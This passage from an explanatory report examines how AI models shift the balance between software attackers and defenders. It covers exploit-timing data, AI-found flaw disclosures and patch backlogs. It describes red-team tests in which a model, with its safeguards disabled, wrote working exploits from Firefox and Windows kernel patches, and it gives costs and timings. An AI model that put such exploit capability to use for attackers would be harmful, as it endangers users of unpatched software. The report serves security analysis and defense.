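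Schneier's long-term forecast depends on defenders removing flaws faster than new software introduces them. He wrote in April that programs written by AI were generally full of flaws, though he expects this to improve as models get better at coding. If it doesn't, automated repair could go on indefinitely without reducing the number of flaws in the software people use.

### "The AI Vulnerability Storm" and Adkins's own statements

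In late August 2025, before the October essay, Adkins and Evron (2025) gave a starker warning in *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming* that within six months AI could make exploitation "so fast it breaks cyber defense." They hoped it would take longer and conceded that older automated methods still outperformed many AI agents at finding flaws. Their immediate advice was mostly conventional: to remove unused code, retire old systems, and buy products that customers can patch without shutting them down.

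After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Evron and two colleagues put together a strategy paper for security managers in three nights, with more than 60 contributors. SANS, a security training organization, lists both Adkins and Schneier among the contributing authors, though they may not endorse every sentence. The May version, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), calls the attackers' advantage "structural." Evron and his co-authors argue that AI lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws faster than organizations can install patches, and that it also speeds up patch diffing.

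The paper is mainly about the near term, and it recommends that organizations set up VulnOps within a year, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Schneier and Raghavan's denial of a permanent imbalance. Schneier does expect more from defense. He thinks defenders will come out ahead, whereas Evron and his co-authors promise managers only that the program will "return risk to pre-Mythos levels."

They also raise a problem that is missing from the 2025 essay. Attackers sometimes tamper with software updates, so some organizations wait before installing a new version in case someone discovers that it is malicious. Waiting conflicts with the advice to patch faster. An automated patching system would have to decide, for each update, whether the known flaw or the new code is the greater risk.

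According to the paper's appendix, exploits now appear much sooner after a flaw is disclosed, but the damage has not grown in proportion, and many of the worst recent incidents involved stolen passwords, deception or compromised suppliers rather than zero-days. Adkins and Evron were therefore more accurate about what AI would soon be able to do than about its effect on cyber defense, which had not broken down by May 2026.

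In March 2026, Adkins and John "Four" Flynn, the security chief of Google DeepMind, gave a talk about using one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to patch them, according to Conference Intel's *[un]prompted 2026*. Evron and his co-authors describe the talk as covering Google's journey to "zero vulnerabilities within two years." That wording is theirs, and the talk's title refers only to how Google is "advancing code security." Schneier calls completely flawless code impossible, though he thinks very good tools could come close. Google is unusually well placed to try because it can change its own source code and update many of its services without asking a vendor or waiting for a customer.

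## What attacks and tests show about known and unknown flaws

Unlike Google, most organizations can't rewrite the software they run. For them, the balance between attack and defense depends on which flaws attackers use, how quickly attackers can turn a patch into an attack, whether unknown flaws run out, and whether fixes reach their machines.

### Which flaws attackers use

Software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, based on more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, attributes 31% of them to exploited flaws and 13% to misused passwords. The breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI is unlikely to explain the change. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the change to slow patching. Organizations had fully fixed only 26%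 of the flaws the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organization had 50% more of them to fix.

Verizon's 31% covers n-days and zero-days together. Researchers who separate the two usually count flaws rather than victims. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google, 2026) counts 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a patch was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Among those the researchers could attribute, companies that sell spyware for the first time accounted for more than state espionage groups did, and criminals seeking money accounted for nine.

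VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, keeps a longer list. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company added 495 flaws to it in the first half of 2026. For 23% of these, attacks began on or before the day the flaw appeared in CVE, the public catalog that gives each disclosed flaw a number. The share in 2025 was 29%. This is only a rough measure of zero-days, because a vendor may release a patch before the catalog entry appears. VulnCheck added 884 flaws in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026), so the percentages work out to about 256 likely zero-days that year and about 116 in the first half of 2026, which is not a faster rate.

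However, disclosures more than doubled. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November 2026, compared with about 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws rises with the total. Applied to the whole count, 1.4% would be about 1,400 flaws, up from 884 in 2025.

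Growth appears smaller in other figures. The 495 flaws in the first half of 2026 are only 12% above the 2025 pace. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges several catalogs, listed 674 newly exploited flaws in eight months, or about 1,000 a year. Its makers advise against dividing exploited flaws by disclosed ones, since disclosures rose partly because more organizations gained the right to issue CVE numbers.

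Google's count rose faster, from 127 flaws that were both disclosed and under attack in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Google's researchers attributed the rise to the rapid exploitation of dangerous flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days." They thought attackers might find it easier to use AI to study patches than to search for new flaws.

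These counts favor the n-day view, but counting victims or losses instead of flaws can give a different answer. Suppose attackers use a zero-day against 20 carefully chosen companies, which lose $10 million each. After the patch comes out, other criminals use the same flaw against 500 slow updaters, which lose $100,000 each. A count of flaws would include this one as a zero-day. However, 96% of the victims were hit through an n-day, and the zero-day attacks caused 80% of the losses. None of the datasets above combines all three measures.

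VulnCheck reports that 56% of the 2025 flaws used by ransomware groups were first discovered through zero-day attacks, about twice the share among exploited flaws in general. Attackers can also use a zero-day against many victims at once. From August 2025, criminals using the name CL0P broke into companies through Oracle's business software, weeks before Oracle had a patch, and then sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organizations. Once Oracle released the patch, the flaw became an n-day for every customer who didn't install it.

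Other attackers can then join in, and Charrier and colleagues saw the gap shrinking between the disclosure of n-days and their widespread use by several groups. For example, in November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical-records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers, and set up vulnerable copies as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were using five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Attacks on decoys also don't show how many clinics lost data.

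The best evidence for a coming change in zero-days is a single incident. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals' plan for a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular computer administration tool. Google had high confidence that AI helped them find and exploit the flaw, partly because their program contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations. An intruder who already had a valid password could use the flaw to skip the second step of a login. Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began, though SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered. The plan still differs from the NCSC's forecast, which linked mass attacks to n-days.

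### How fast a patch becomes an exploit

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues published tests of how much AI shortens the work of turning a patch into an exploit. They gave Anthropic's models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, with copies of that program from before and after each patch. The models had no internet access. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file that the program should not be able to reach, and if it failed on the patched copy.

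Mythos Preview wrote exploits for eight of the 18 patches, and the next best model, Opus 4.8, wrote them for two. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour and the whole set about 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues timed each patch separately and used the fastest of three attempts, so the 12-hour figure assumes that an attacker runs all the attempts at once. Users had to wait longer for protection, with a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Firefox's public source code and the release that contained it.

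The second test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and turned one rated "unlikely" into a full exploit. Xiao and colleagues compared these times with Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organization's computers. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of those computers, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

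An attacker would need more than these exploits. The Firefox exploits worked against a standalone JavaScript engine, and a complete browser has further defenses. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. An outside attacker would also have to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which Xiao and colleagues had turned off. Even Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit for more than half the patches in each test.

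Garrity's data from real attacks show a smaller change. The median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication was about 200, similar to 2024 and 2025. If AI had already made it possible to exploit most patches within hours and criminals were doing so, that number should have risen sharply. These data end in June, and evidence of attacks often surfaces months later, so they can't rule out a rise in the second half of the year.

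Industry charts of "time to exploit" often show a much steeper fall, but most of it came before AI models could write exploits. The delay from patch to attack was 59 days for WannaCry in 2017 and about two weeks for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in networking equipment, in 2023. AI exploit writing was still at an early stage at the start of 2026, according to the security researcher Timothée Chauvin in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. Some charts include zero-days, for which the delay is negative because the attack precedes the patch. A few more zero-days can then lower the average even if nobody has become faster at studying patches.

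### Whether unknown flaws run out

Chauvin expects AI to help attackers write exploits, but expects its ability to find flaws to eventually help defenders. He reasons that attackers can use a flaw as a zero-day only if defenders haven't also found it. When people did the searching, each side could examine only a little of the world's software, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. The two sides rarely found the same flaws, so attackers could use most of theirs as zero-days. AI can search far more code, and if defenders use it to find nearly every flaw, attackers will have almost no zero-days left.

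The period in between could be worse than either extreme. Suppose a program has 1,000 severe flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently. If each side finds 5%, the attackers find 50 and keep about 47 that the defenders missed. If each side finds 80%, the attackers find 800 and keep 160. Both sides have to find more than 95% before the attackers have fewer usable flaws than they had at 5%.

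Two things could make the transition easier. Chauvin suspects that attackers and defenders who use the same model on the same code will find many of the same flaws, so their searches would overlap more than the calculation assumes. Defenders can also search new software before its release, when attackers usually can't see it. But the calculation overstates defenders' progress because it treats every flaw they find as repaired.

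Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model can find as many old flaws in that code. He argues that nobody had searched most of these programs before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. Provos's success with cheaper models on his old OpenBSD error fits this.

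The opposing view is that each better model will find flaws too subtle for the one before it, so the supply of flaws would last much longer. Chauvin considers this reasonable and calls his own figure a best guess. He names some types of flaw that are hard to find by reading code, such as errors that appear only when two operations happen in the wrong order. In Lohn and Jackson's terms, the two sides disagree about whether better models keep the rate of discovery from falling.

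Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That fits Chauvin's explanation that Mythos Preview found so much partly because it was the first model anyone had used to search most of this code. The unclear gain in finding flaws gives less support to the 70 to 80% figure, because a model only slightly better at searching could have missed the same difficult flaws as its predecessors.

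Anthropic's running total grew from about 23,000 findings in May 2026 to almost 38,000 in early November, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the growth could come from searching more programs or from finding more in the same ones. A better test would be to run each new model on code that earlier models had searched and the code's owners had since repaired, then count the new severe flaws it finds. Even a good result would be weak evidence about factory controllers and other commercial products that outsiders have hardly examined.

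### Whether repairs reach machines

Those findings come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source groups search important software with Mythos. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of the results. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. He also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, so maintainers also have to check claims that turn out to be wrong.

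The ledger understates what Glasswing has achieved. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. By the end of November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, according to Anthropic figures cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That raises the repaired share from about 4% to 12% in four weeks, which suggests that the ledger had been slow to record repairs. But about seven in eight reported flaws still had no confirmed patch.

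Many of those flaws may never be used. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found attacks on only two of them. Garrity's earlier review of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Maintainers still have to read every report to learn which ones matter. *Security Stagflation*, an essay from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, argues that the backlog has forced some programs that pay for reports, including curl's, to close.

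Large vendors can repair flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported that month in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. The technology editor Wilson (2026) warns in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that such totals are a poor measure of risk because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. They are also a poor measure of the work needed to install the fixes, since one update can contain hundreds.

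Mozilla now issues small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month, so attackers have less time to study a fix in the public source code before users can get it. For organizations whose software is harder to update, Verizon's median of 43 days is a better guide to how long patching takes, and it was rising before AI began finding flaws in large numbers.

Starting in 2027, Anthropic will cut the time it gives maintainers before disclosing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company is making the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. A shorter window gives an attacker less time to use the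 flaw in secret, but it could also make flaws public before overworked volunteers have repaired them.

### When a rumor is enough

Even 30 days may be too long if details of a flaw leak. Open-source maintainers often agree to keep a flaw secret, under an embargo, until a patch is ready. In September, Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) relayed a warning from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw well before the public patch, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Willison commented that existing embargoes seemed incompatible with discovery at this speed.

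One expert's experience doesn't show how often a stranger with a vaguer hint would succeed. But if strangers regularly do, the distinction between zero-days and n-days becomes less useful. An unpatched flaw that attackers have heard about is a zero-day by the NCSC's definition but not by Xiao and colleagues', as Log4Shell was in the days before Apache's official release. The attacker has a clue, as with an n-day, but the owner is as exposed as with a zero-day, because installing patches faster can't help until a patch exists. Anthropic's ledger lists thousands of flaws that have been reported but not repaired, so rumors have plenty of time to spread.
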